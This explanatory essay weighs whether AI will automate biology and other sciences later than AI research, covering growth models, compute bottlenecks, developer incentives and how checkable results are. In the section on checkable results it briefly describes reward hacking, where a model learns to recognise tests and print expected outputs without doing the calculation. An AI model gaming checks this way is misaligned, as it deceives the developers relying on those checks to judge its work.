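# Will AI automate biology and other sciences later than AI research?

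## What it means to automate AI research, biology and other sciences

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems use them to do a growing part of their own research, and many forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress sharply. AI might automate other sciences, such as cell biology, drug discovery, mathematics and materials science, at about the same time or years later.

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Some people call it capabilities research, and most of the technical literature calls it AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes data collection, new training procedures and even chip design in it. The "other sciences" are all fields whose direct product is something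 else. Because this definition sorts fields by product rather than method, research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want) counts as one of the other sciences, even though alignment researchers write much the same code and use the same chips as capabilities researchers. The other sciences therefore range from fields that need only a computer to fields that need laboratory animals such as mice.

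### The stages of a piece of research

Scientists have no official list of steps, but six stages cover most of what they do: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, analysing the data and judging the result. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the database that breaks American jobs into tasks, splits AI research alone into more than sixty parts. Toner and colleagues add that a research organisation also has to raise money, hire people and keep its machines running. A biology laboratory has to do all of this and also maintain equipment such as freezers.

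One example of an AI experiment is a test that the developer Anthropic repeats with each model it releases and describes in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic gives Claude, its AI model, a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Anthropic therefore supplies the question, and Claude has to come up with a hypothesis, such as that the program wastes time copying the same numbers in and out of memory. The experiment is simple to design, because Claude can rewrite only that part and time both versions. Running it takes a command and some waiting. To analyze the results, Claude compares the two times and looks at the checks. The results are also easy to judge, because a version that runs faster and passes is better, and Claude can keep it and look for the next improvement. By April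 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Suppose a cell biologist has a cancer drug that kills most of the tumour cells in a dish but always leaves some alive. She decides to investigate why. She hypothesizes that the survivors carry a protein in their outer membrane that pumps the drug back out. To test this, she plans to disable the gene for the pump in one batch of cells, leave it intact in another, and give both the same range of doses. She cuts the gene with CRISPR (a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place), grows the edited cells for some weeks, and reads their DNA to confirm that the cut worked. She then adds the drug to both batches, waits about three days, counts the living cells, and plots survival against dose for each batch.

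If the edited cells die at lower doses, her hypothesis could be right. But the editing could also have left the cells so sickly that anything would have killed them, or one batch could have had a contaminated growth medium. Ruling out these explanations takes more experiments and more weeks of growing cells. Even a solid result in a dish doesn't show that tumours in patients behave the same way.

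Most stages of the biologist's experiment are thinking and computing, as in Claude's. An AI system could propose the pump, plan the doses and draw the curves without touching a cell. The two experiments differ most in how long they take to run and how hard their results are to judge. But the comparison makes AI research look slightly easier to automate than it is, because Anthropic had fixed the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and much of AI research has neither. Anthropic says the remaining human advantage is in choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and noticing when an approach is a dead end, which are the stages at the start and end of the list.

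### Automation and assistance

Automating a science means having AI systems and machines do its research tasks with little or no human labour, while using AI as a tool is assistance. People do not keep to this distinction. Toner and colleagues deliberately drop it and define AI R&D automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research, which includes an AI researcher asking a chatbot to fix a plotting script.

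Epoch AI's finer scale rates each task from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2 it assists, speeding up parts of a task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 3 it collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it does the whole task on its own. The line between assistance and automation falls most naturally between 3 and 4, although a system at 4 still has a supervisor. Anthropic rates its own AI research on this scale, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

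An AI system can rate highly on individual tasks in a science without automating the whole science. For example, it might pick the gene, write the protocol and interpret the curves, all at level 4, while a technician spends three weeks feeding cells. AI would then have taken over much of the biologist's thinking, but the science would still depend on manual work by people. Automating a wet lab (a laboratory that works with cells, chemicals and other physical samples) requires machines as well as software. In an autonomous laboratory, software plans the experiments and machines carry them out with little human help.

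### The intelligence explosion and transformative AI

The order in which sciences automate matters partly because some people expect AI research to speed itself up. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Better chips could drive one, but chip factories take years to build, whereas a developer can put an improved model to work on its successor almost at once. Most of the discussion is therefore about software, meaning algorithms, code, training data and research methods. AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that add to it further.

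Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. Models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that runs for up to eight hours, about one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten in either direction. Today's leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as current systems.

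A workforce of that size would not guarantee an explosion, because ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues borrow a model of this from growth economics:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). How that growth rate changes depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality takes less time than the last. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

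Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With values like these, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and after a year and a half AI would be progressing ten times faster than now. These figures are calculated from thin data. In two of the three areas the range of uncertainty extends well below 1, and the data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, which may have made software progress look easier than it is. The equation also leaves out several things that would slow progress, including limited computing power for experiments, limited training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can last three months or more.

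Automated AI research produces better AI, but someone still has to use that AI to make discoveries in other fields, such as a new vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that using AI this way would produce a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade. They expect mathematics and computational biology to speed up more than drug development, because drug development depends on slow or expensive experiments.

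The usual term for AI that causes a change of that size is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky defined it in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* because readers kept underestimating how large a change this meant. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. The definition is still loose. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to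 the industrial revolution" would consist of.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, whereas an intelligence explosion concerns the speed of AI progress, and either could happen without the other. AI progress could accelerate enormously inside a few companies while hospitals, farms and factories changed little. Toner and colleagues take that possibility seriously, and warn that people outside those companies might see little until the new systems began operating in the wider world. How long this gap lasted would depend heavily on how soon other sciences were automated too. Karnofsky's fuller definition of transformative AI, which LessWrong's *Transformative AI* reproduces, begins with AI systems that can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology.

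### Lags in skill, in effort and in results

"Biology will be automated later" can mean several things, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

Biology would have a lag in skill if AI systems could do the tasks of AI research but not yet those of biology. For example, an AI system might be able to find the fault in a crashed training run but unable to tell whether a plate of dead cells was the result of a working drug or a contaminated growth medium. Experts at the Georgetown workshop split over whether to expect such a lag. Some found it self-evident that an AI system highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other things. Others thought that developers would first have to gather data and adapt their systems to each new field, at considerable cost. Toner and colleagues trace much of the dispute to uncertainty about how little data an AI system will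 need to learn an unfamiliar task (its "sample efficiency"), and about how far even the best experts in a field must proceed by trial and error, with each experiment shaped by the one before.

A lag in effort can occur even when the AI is capable of the work. A model might be able to search genetic data for drug targets against a neglected parasite, while the company that owns it devotes its computing power, money and staff to training the next model. Daniel Paleka expects something like this in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). He predicts a year or two in which the public models do far worse than they could at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best people are working on something else. He thinks developers would then automate the other tasks quickly, so people in those jobs would feel the change later but more abruptly.

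Even when AI systems do the research, the results can take a long time to reach patients. An AI system might design a promising antibody in an afternoon, but animal studies would still take months, and a trial testing whether a drug lets people live five years longer cannot finish in one year. Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect of an intelligence explosion very seriously, acknowledge that even AI systems superhuman in every field might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.

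A person can consistently accept one of these lags and deny another. Someone who thinks intelligence carries over easily between fields may expect AI to match the best biologists in the same month as it matches the best AI researchers, but still expect the first resulting medicine a decade later. An investor who has seen how much money goes into AI drug discovery may see no lag in effort but a serious lag in skill, reasoning that nobody has written down what experienced bench scientists know.

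The lags also have different remedies. More money and computing power could end a lag in effort fairly quickly, but would not shorten the five-year trial. A shortage of new medicines would not by itself show which explanation was right, because it would be consistent with all of them. One lag can also cause another. AI systems need experimental results to learn from, so slow experiments can delay both a cure and the systems' ability to find the next one.

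### The main answers

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks how good AI is at everything besides AI research, and people's answers fall roughly into three camps. Some expect the other sciences to follow within months, because AI systems that can replace AI researchers could either replace biologists too or soon build systems that can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes furthest in this direction, claiming that automating AI research is enough.

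Others expect AI to automate biology years after it automates AI research. They argue that automating biology requires experiments that nobody can speed up and data that nobody has collected yet, however good AI becomes at improving itself.

The remaining camp doubts that biology and other sciences have to be automated later than AI research. Drug companies and other firms will pay for AI that does their research, and that demand could lead developers to automate biology sooner, while they are still automating AI research. Even Paleka, who thinks developers have almost no reason yet to automate anything but AI research, makes an exception for work that raises capital or earns money.

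## Why AI developers put AI research first

Chan and colleagues think AI systems may well automate AI research before most other work. They argue that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that automating it would give a company a major advantage over its rivals. They add that AI companies have data on their own work, and expertise in it, that nobody else can match.

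Digital, easily scored work is easier for AI systems to learn, so their skill in biology could lag behind their skill in AI research. Developers also gain a competitive edge from automating AI research, so they could turn to biology later even if both fields were equally easy to automate.

### How biology compares

AI researchers can do nearly all of their work on a computer. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI roughly tested how far this is true of medical scientists. It guessed which of the 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for the job need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic, mathematics and code. Six did, including writing journal articles and applying for grants. Only one of the five most important tasks did, and the other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

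This probably makes biology look more physical than it is. Epoch AI also guessed that AI couldn't plan and direct studies of disease, which takes coordination and long stretches of work but no lab work. AI systems have become much better at long projects since then. And some biology is already almost entirely data analysis. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a project with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, in which thousands of AI agents searched data from millions of brain cells for leads on diseases such as Alzheimer's. But people had to collect the data first, and a lead is only a suggestion for another experiment.

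Biology also has clear measures of success, but they take longer to obtain. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the change helped, whereas Chan and colleagues expect advances in biology to depend more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports figures from two of Anthropic's partners. Divergence Labs used Claude to produce about 35,000 molecular designs for an allergy treatment in a month. BigHat Biosciences combined Claude with automated equipment to make and test about 1,010 variants of two antibody fragments in ten weeks, or about 14 a day. How tightly an antibody binds its target can be measured as definitely as how fast a program runs, but the measurement takes longer and is a poorer guide to the final goal, which is whether patients recover.

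Some AI research is also hard to score. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student said that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field.

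The two fields differ most in the competitive edge they give a developer. A better training method improves everything the developer sells, as well as the system that will look for the next method. A better arthritis drug earns money but doesn't improve the model. Drug development can also put an AI company in conflict with its customers. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story from September 2026, drug companies that use Claude may worry that Anthropic will learn from their programmes, even though it walls off their data. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said concerns about competition were partly why Anthropic is not running clinical trials for now.

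Developers also have better data and more expertise for AI research than for other sciences. A developer has its own code, records of its failed training runs, and staff who can explain the failures. The comparable records of failed drugs belong mostly to drug companies. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that such companies have far less expertise in every field other than AI. The researcher thought they should therefore sell their models to people with that expertise, rather than try to automate everything themselves. If that is right, developers' limited expertise in biology need not delay its automation much. Genentech and Novo Nordisk have the data, and Anthropic already supplies both with AI tools.

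### The compounding argument

Even a developer who cared only about curing disease might put AI research first. AI research enlarges and improves the AI workforce, so a year of it now could yield many years' worth of biology research later. The size of this gain depends on r, the returns to research effort, which has to be above 1 for progress to keep speeding up.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a model makes attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well). In each area, they compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, which they used as a stand-in for research effort.

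The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 but are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, and one of the other two intervals starts at 0.38.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Modern language models use residual connections, a design that draws heavily on computer vision research, but a count of language papers misses that research. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated effort from OpenAI's spending on computing power and its number of staff since late 2022. They put continuously compounded annual growth at about 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight, so the combined input grew at about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold. They suspect this estimate is too low because it leaves out academic research, whose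 inputs have probably grown more slowly.

Chan and colleagues mention further reasons why r could be higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. They also count a smarter AI researcher as some number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius. Whatever r is now, it must eventually drop below 1, because software cannot keep improving forever on the same chips.

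### A toy model of when to switch to biology

A toy model can illustrate the trade-off, though it is not a forecast. A developer has an AI workforce of size A, which starts at 1. The developer assigns a share s of it to AI research and the rest to biology, and wants to get as much biology done as possible within T years.

dA/dt = g · s · A

biology output per year = (1 − s) · A

Here g is the rate at which the workforce grows when all of it does AI research. A constant g corresponds to r = 1.

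A unit of labour can either do biology now or do AI research, which adds g units of labour that can do biology for all the remaining time. AI research is the better choice as long as g times the remaining time is more than 1. The best plan is to put all labour into AI research until 1/g years before the end, and then to put it all into biology. If the switch happens at time t and the end is at time T, the total biology done is (T − t) · e^(gt), which calculus shows is largest when T − t = 1/g.

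Suppose that the workforce doubles every six months, a little slower than the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use for software efficiency. g is then 1.39 a year, and 1/g is about 0.7 years. With a horizon of five years, the developer does no biology for almost four years and four months. By then the workforce is about 377 times its original size, and in the remaining months it does as much biology as the original workforce would have done in 270 years. Working only on biology from the first day would have produced five years' worth, and splitting the workforce evenly between biology and AI research throughout would have produced 22.

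For most of those five years, this developer would look the same as one with no interest in biology. It could also deceive itself, because the rule depends on a fixed end date. A developer that always plans five years ahead will find each year that the time to switch is still more than four years away. The total also counts a cure in year five as much as a cure in year one, although only the earlier cure could help a patient with two years to live.

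The best time to switch also depends heavily on the growth rate. If r is above 1, growth speeds up and the best time moves even closer to the end. If r is below 1 and growth has slowed to one doubling every two years, the developer should switch with almost three years left.

**Laboratory time.** Suppose that every biological finding needs three years in the laboratory after the AI's work, and that no amount of intelligence can shorten this. Only ideas that reach the laboratory by the end of year two can then produce anything by year five. The developer should therefore switch to biology after about 1.3 years and return to AI research at the end of year two. The total falls from about 270 to about 4. Starting on biology immediately yields 2, so waiting is still better, but only by a factor of two. If the laboratory work took longer than about 4.3 years, the developer should start on biology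 immediately. OpenAI puts the average time from finding a drug's target to approval in the United States at 10 to 15 years, so work on new medicines would produce nothing within five years.

Suppose instead that a rival puts its whole workforce on AI research. A developer that gives a steady 20% of its workforce to biology will have 256 times its original workforce after five years, while the rival will have 1,024 times. If customers and investors go to whichever company has the best model, the first to switch risks losing them, and the switch at 4.3 years may never come. But competition also costs money. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that to do so they must show investors growing revenue. Biology that brings in revenue can pay for the chips that AI research needs, so it isn't really a diversion.

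**Scarce computing power.** AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Suppose a developer has only enough computing power to keep ten times its original workforce busy. The workforce reaches that size after about 20 months, and any extra labour can then go to biology without slowing AI research. Work on biology starts years earlier than in the basic model, but less work gets done overall because the workforce grows more slowly. One objection is that the extra AI workers run on chips too, and the developer might prefer to use those chips for more experiments.

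| Plan | When biology starts | Biology finished by year 5, in years of work by the original workforce |
|---|---|---|
| All biology | At once | 5 |
| Half AI research, half biology | At once | 22 |
| Best plan in the basic model | 4.3 years | 270 |
| Best plan with three years of laboratory time | 1.3 years | 4 |
| Best plan when experiments can occupy only ten times the original workforce | 1.7 years | 80 |

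### Whether computing power limits AI research

The evidence on this is poor, and the answer could overturn the compounding argument. Ho and Whitfill point out that if AI workers multiply while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, only part of the research input grows. They estimate that labour accounts for about a third of that input, so every estimate of r should be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and software progress would slow even after full automation.

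That calculation assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which measures how well labour can make up for missing experiments. When the elasticity is above 1, more labour can compensate for scarce computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale. When it is below 1, extra labour can increase research output only up to a limit. At 0, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone adds nothing. Ho and Whitfill's correction uses an elasticity of exactly 1.

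Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from what four AI companies spent between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power substitutes easily for researchers, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment near their scale became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

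So the same 27 data points support an intelligence explosion or nearly rule one out, depending on whether research needs experiments close to full scale. The second result is probably less reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of full-scale experiments never changed. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that automated researchers might get better at this.

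Even if computing power limits how much AI can speed up AI research, that limit could be quite high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) works through a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, enough to compress years of progress into months. Epoch AI prefers to compare AI research with American manufacturing, where one study estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. In the same kind of formula, with equal weight on labour and computing power, that figure would limit the speed-up to about fivefold.

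Even if AI research could use only a limited amount of AI labour, developers would not necessarily move the rest to biology. A million AI biologists sharing a few thousand laboratory benches would be short of equipment, much like a million AI researchers sharing a fixed set of chips. The spare AIs might be more useful in mathematics, where most of the work needs neither laboratory benches nor chips for experiments.

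### The case for ordinary work

Epoch AI doubts that developers should concentrate on research of any kind. It estimates that research and development, private and public together, accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Epoch AI argues that developers who want to create value with AI should automate the work that employers already spend the most on wages for, which is mostly ordinary work. Companies also capture only part of the value of their research, because others copy or build on it.

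Epoch AI concludes that AI companies will profit more from building systems that can browse the web, operate office software and do routine white-collar jobs than from building a scientific genius. It also expects AI to take over a large share of these jobs before it can fully automate research, because research requires most of the same skills and more.

This is a good argument against assuming that AI research must come first, but it gives little reason to expect biology to come first instead, because medical research has the same spillovers and involves more physical work. Patents do let drug companies keep more of the value of their inventions than most inventors can, which slightly strengthens the case for biology. The argument also applies better to an average company than to an AI developer, whose research improves the product that Epoch AI wants it to sell. And the automation of AI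 research has moved faster than one would expect if ordinary jobs came first. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude already leads about a quarter of the work at the company. That is still far from the full automation that Epoch AI had in mind, so its prediction could still come true.

### What developers spend on biology

Developers do invest in biology, and more visibly in 2026 than before. Kauderer-Abrams confirmed to Reuters that Anthropic has built a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area. One person familiar with the project said Anthropic wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with limited human help, though the company says human oversight remains essential. A spokesperson said the lab is not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic has also bought the startup Coefficient Bio, released the Claude Science software, and launched the Model Hardware Standard, which helps AI systems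 operate laboratory and other equipment. Kauderer-Abrams says life sciences is one of the company's biggest investment areas by headcount and resources.

OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio in October 2026. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, describes it as a startup that builds AI agents to help drug companies manage drug development. OpenAI plans to combine it with Rosalind, its models and tools for life science research. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also owns a drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Business Standard reports that Isomorphic has worked for years towards testing a drug in people and has postponed its target for doing so to the end of 2026.

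None of these accounts compares spending on biology with spending on AI research, so it is hard to tell how much of a company's effort goes to biology. Media reports put the price of Coefficient Bio at about $400 million in stock, which is a lot for a biology startup but only 0.02% of the $2 trillion valuation at which Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public. Biology could also be one of the biggest investment areas and still receive much less than AI research.

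AI developers could make a lot of money from biology, but this is uncertain. In CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, the Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan says that a company like Eli Lilly would pay hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to make its arthritis drug 2% better. He also says Anthropic has not yet worked out how its biology work will become lucrative, and that coding remains its best-proven product. Anthropic already earns revenue by selling Claude to drug companies, but a drug of its own might not earn any for more than a decade. The company also says it will choose diseases that the industry finds financially unattractive.

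So profit can't be the whole motive. Khan thinks an AI company that helped cure a disease would earn a great deal of public trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a more personal reason, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Motives like these could lead a company to keep funding biology even when the next model is a better investment, though probably not at the same scale.

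Governments can add money where companies see too little profit. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and work to prevent the use of AI in biological weapons. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and plans to give the lab access to its models. The public money has attracted resources that developers might otherwise have spent on AI research, but the sums are small for an industry whose companies raise tens of billions of dollars at a time.

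### Who gets to use the best models

Biologists outside the AI companies could make up for developers' lack of interest, provided they can use the best models. Field and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models for internal use, 4 expected a public release, and 6 thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. More broadly, 17 of the 25 expected companies and governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves.

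The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, people cited scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot run AI research at the same time. One former employee of a leading AI company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a biology laboratory would have to pay a great deal to outbid the developer's own researchers for computing power.

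On the other hand, interviewees also raised financial pressure in ten interviews, usually the need to satisfy investors and earn revenue. In four interviews, they mentioned the value outside experts could get from using the models in their own fields, which developers could share in by charging for access.

The interviews included only 25 of the 182 people invited and took place in August and September 2025, so they are a weak guide to what companies will do now. Several interviewees expected something between secrecy and full release. One doctoral student predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it to themselves, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. Biologists would then get useful AI that was always somewhat behind what AI researchers had, even if nobody had decided to put biology second.

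## Why some scientific results are harder to check than others

Even a developer that cared equally about biology and AI research would probably find AI research easier to automate, because a computer can check more of its results. Developers train AI systems to do research largely through reinforcement learning, which needs information about whether each attempt was good.

### How a checkable result trains a model

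*RLVE* (2025) describes training environments for reinforcement learning, each built from a question template, a program that generates problems, and a checker program that scores the answers. In one environment, the model has to sort a list of numbers, and raising the difficulty makes the list longer.

Suppose the first program produces a list of 30 numbers. The model makes eight attempts, which differ because language models pick their words partly at random. The checker gives each attempt 1 if the list is in order and 0 if it isn't. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The training software then adjusts the model to make attempts like the two successes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. It repeats this over many thousands of problems. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes the goal as

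maximise E[R(y, y\*)]

where y is the model's answer, y\* is the reference answer, R is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over all problems and attempts.

Many checkers don't need a reference answer. To check a sorted list, a program only has to confirm that the numbers are the original ones and that none is smaller than the one before it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes similar checks for larger tasks, in which a computer runs code against tests or a proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of a mathematical proof.

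If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, because none is better than average. When each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is about 1 − e^(−pk), a formula that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses for tasks with a perfect checker. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a 95% chance of seeing a success takes about 3,000 attempts. A computer can test 3,000 short programs in about an hour. BigHat's automated laboratory, which made and tested about 14 antibody variants a day, would need about seven months for 3,000.

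Programs that check answers are hard to write well, even for software tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, says that a checker should run hundreds of times without failing, and that two experts who read the task should write checkers that accept the same solutions. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains AI agents to operate graphical programs, requires every checker to give 0 to the untouched starting state and 1 to a finished example. It then tests the checker separately, because a checker can score the example correctly and still not match the instruction. Checkers in mathematics also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) adjusts training to allow for checkers that sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

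Training a model against a reasonably good checker can also make that checker less reliable. *The Verification Horizon*, a study of rewards for coding agents, warns that optimisation widens the gap between what a checker measures and what the developer wanted. For example, a model might learn to write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs without calculating them.

### Checks during the work

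Easy checks also help after training, when the model does real work. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where "SWE" stands for software engineering. An AI system with a large programming project can write tests, fix the faults they reveal, and run them again for as long as someone pays for the computing. It makes many bad decisions, but few do lasting damage because it can keep finding and fixing them.

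Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 that AI systems could succeed about half the time on easily checked software projects that would take a person between a month and several years, as long as the projects needed few new ideas. He thought these projects were about 20 times longer than the tasks AI systems could manage in tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities by how long tasks take skilled people. He had previously expected them to be about four times longer.

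He also tested this himself by giving AI agents two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. On an AI research task that was just as easy to check, improving something already well optimised, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding and choosing between ideas, and spent most of their time on small tweaks. Being easy to check therefore helps much less when the work depends on having a good idea.

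Greenblatt sorts tasks into those an AI system can check for itself, those a developer can check in training but the system can't check in use, and those that are hard to check in either setting. He thinks performance drops most when the system can no longer check its own work. This is a problem for biology. A developer could train a model to predict the results of old experiments, because those results are already recorded. But if a biologist asked the model why her tumour cells survived a new drug, there would be no recorded answer, and the model would need a laboratory to find out whether it was right.

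A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offered another explanation for the AI systems' success on long software projects. The projects may be easy to split up, so a large team could also finish them by fixing one failed test at a time, even if each person worked for only a few days and knew little about the whole. If so, the AI systems are doing many short tasks, and developers shouldn't expect them to do as well on work that is hard to divide. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that a system able to do a week's work at a time could still speed up AI research a lot if enough copies were running. Some biology is also easy to divide, such as screening thousands of compounds, but working out why a promising drug failed in patients probably isn't.

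### What makes a result hard to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and a checker can accurately score many solutions at once, within seconds, on a scale from worse to better. Biological work can fall short of this ideal in several ways, each with a different remedy.

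Some checks are expensive. A company that wants to know whether a new antibody is toxic may have to give it to monkeys, which produces a fairly clear answer but costs far too much to repeat for thousands of candidates. The company can address this by spending more, or by using monkeys only for the few candidates that pass cheaper tests. Cost alone will probably delay automation less than the other difficulties.

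Money helps much less when a test is slow. To learn whether a drug makes mice live longer, a biologist has to wait two or three years for the mice to die, however many she buys. A one-minute software test can be run about 525,600 times in sequence in a year, while a two-week cell assay (a standard measurement made on living cells) can be run only 26 times. The software figure is an upper limit, since an AI system also needs time to write each new version. A laboratory could match the total by running about 20,000 assays in parallel each round, perhaps with robots, but it would still have only 26 chances a year to act on the results. If an engineer improves an enzyme through 40 changes, each of which depends on the result of the last, testing them would take 40 minutes with a one-minute test and about a year and a half with a two-week assay.

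Noise makes some results harder to check. A biologist who measures how many cells survive a drug gets a slightly different number each time, because both the cells and the pipetting vary. Suppose her measurements have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and she wants to detect a drug that lowers survival by 10 points. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), she needs about 63 dishes with the drug and 63 without. More dishes help only if their errors are independent. If every treated dish contains the same contaminated growth medium, the contamination shifts all 63 measurements in the same direction.

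Random errors in a training signal mostly increase the number of attempts a model needs to learn. Suppose a checker gives good attempts 1 and bad ones 0, but gets 30% of each wrong. A good attempt still scores 0.4 more on average than a bad one, but the model needs roughly six times as many attempts to learn the same amount. Consistent errors do more harm, because the model learns to produce whatever the checker wrongly rewards.

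In other cases the only check is an expert's taste. An experienced biologist may decide that a surprising result is too clean to trust, or that a proposed mechanism isn't worth three months of work. Reis-Filho and Chang, who write about what AI would need to make biomedical discoveries, say that even when experts write down their principles, different people or systems applying them reach the same judgement only about three-quarters of the time. A model trained on one biologist's verdicts would also learn her blind spots.

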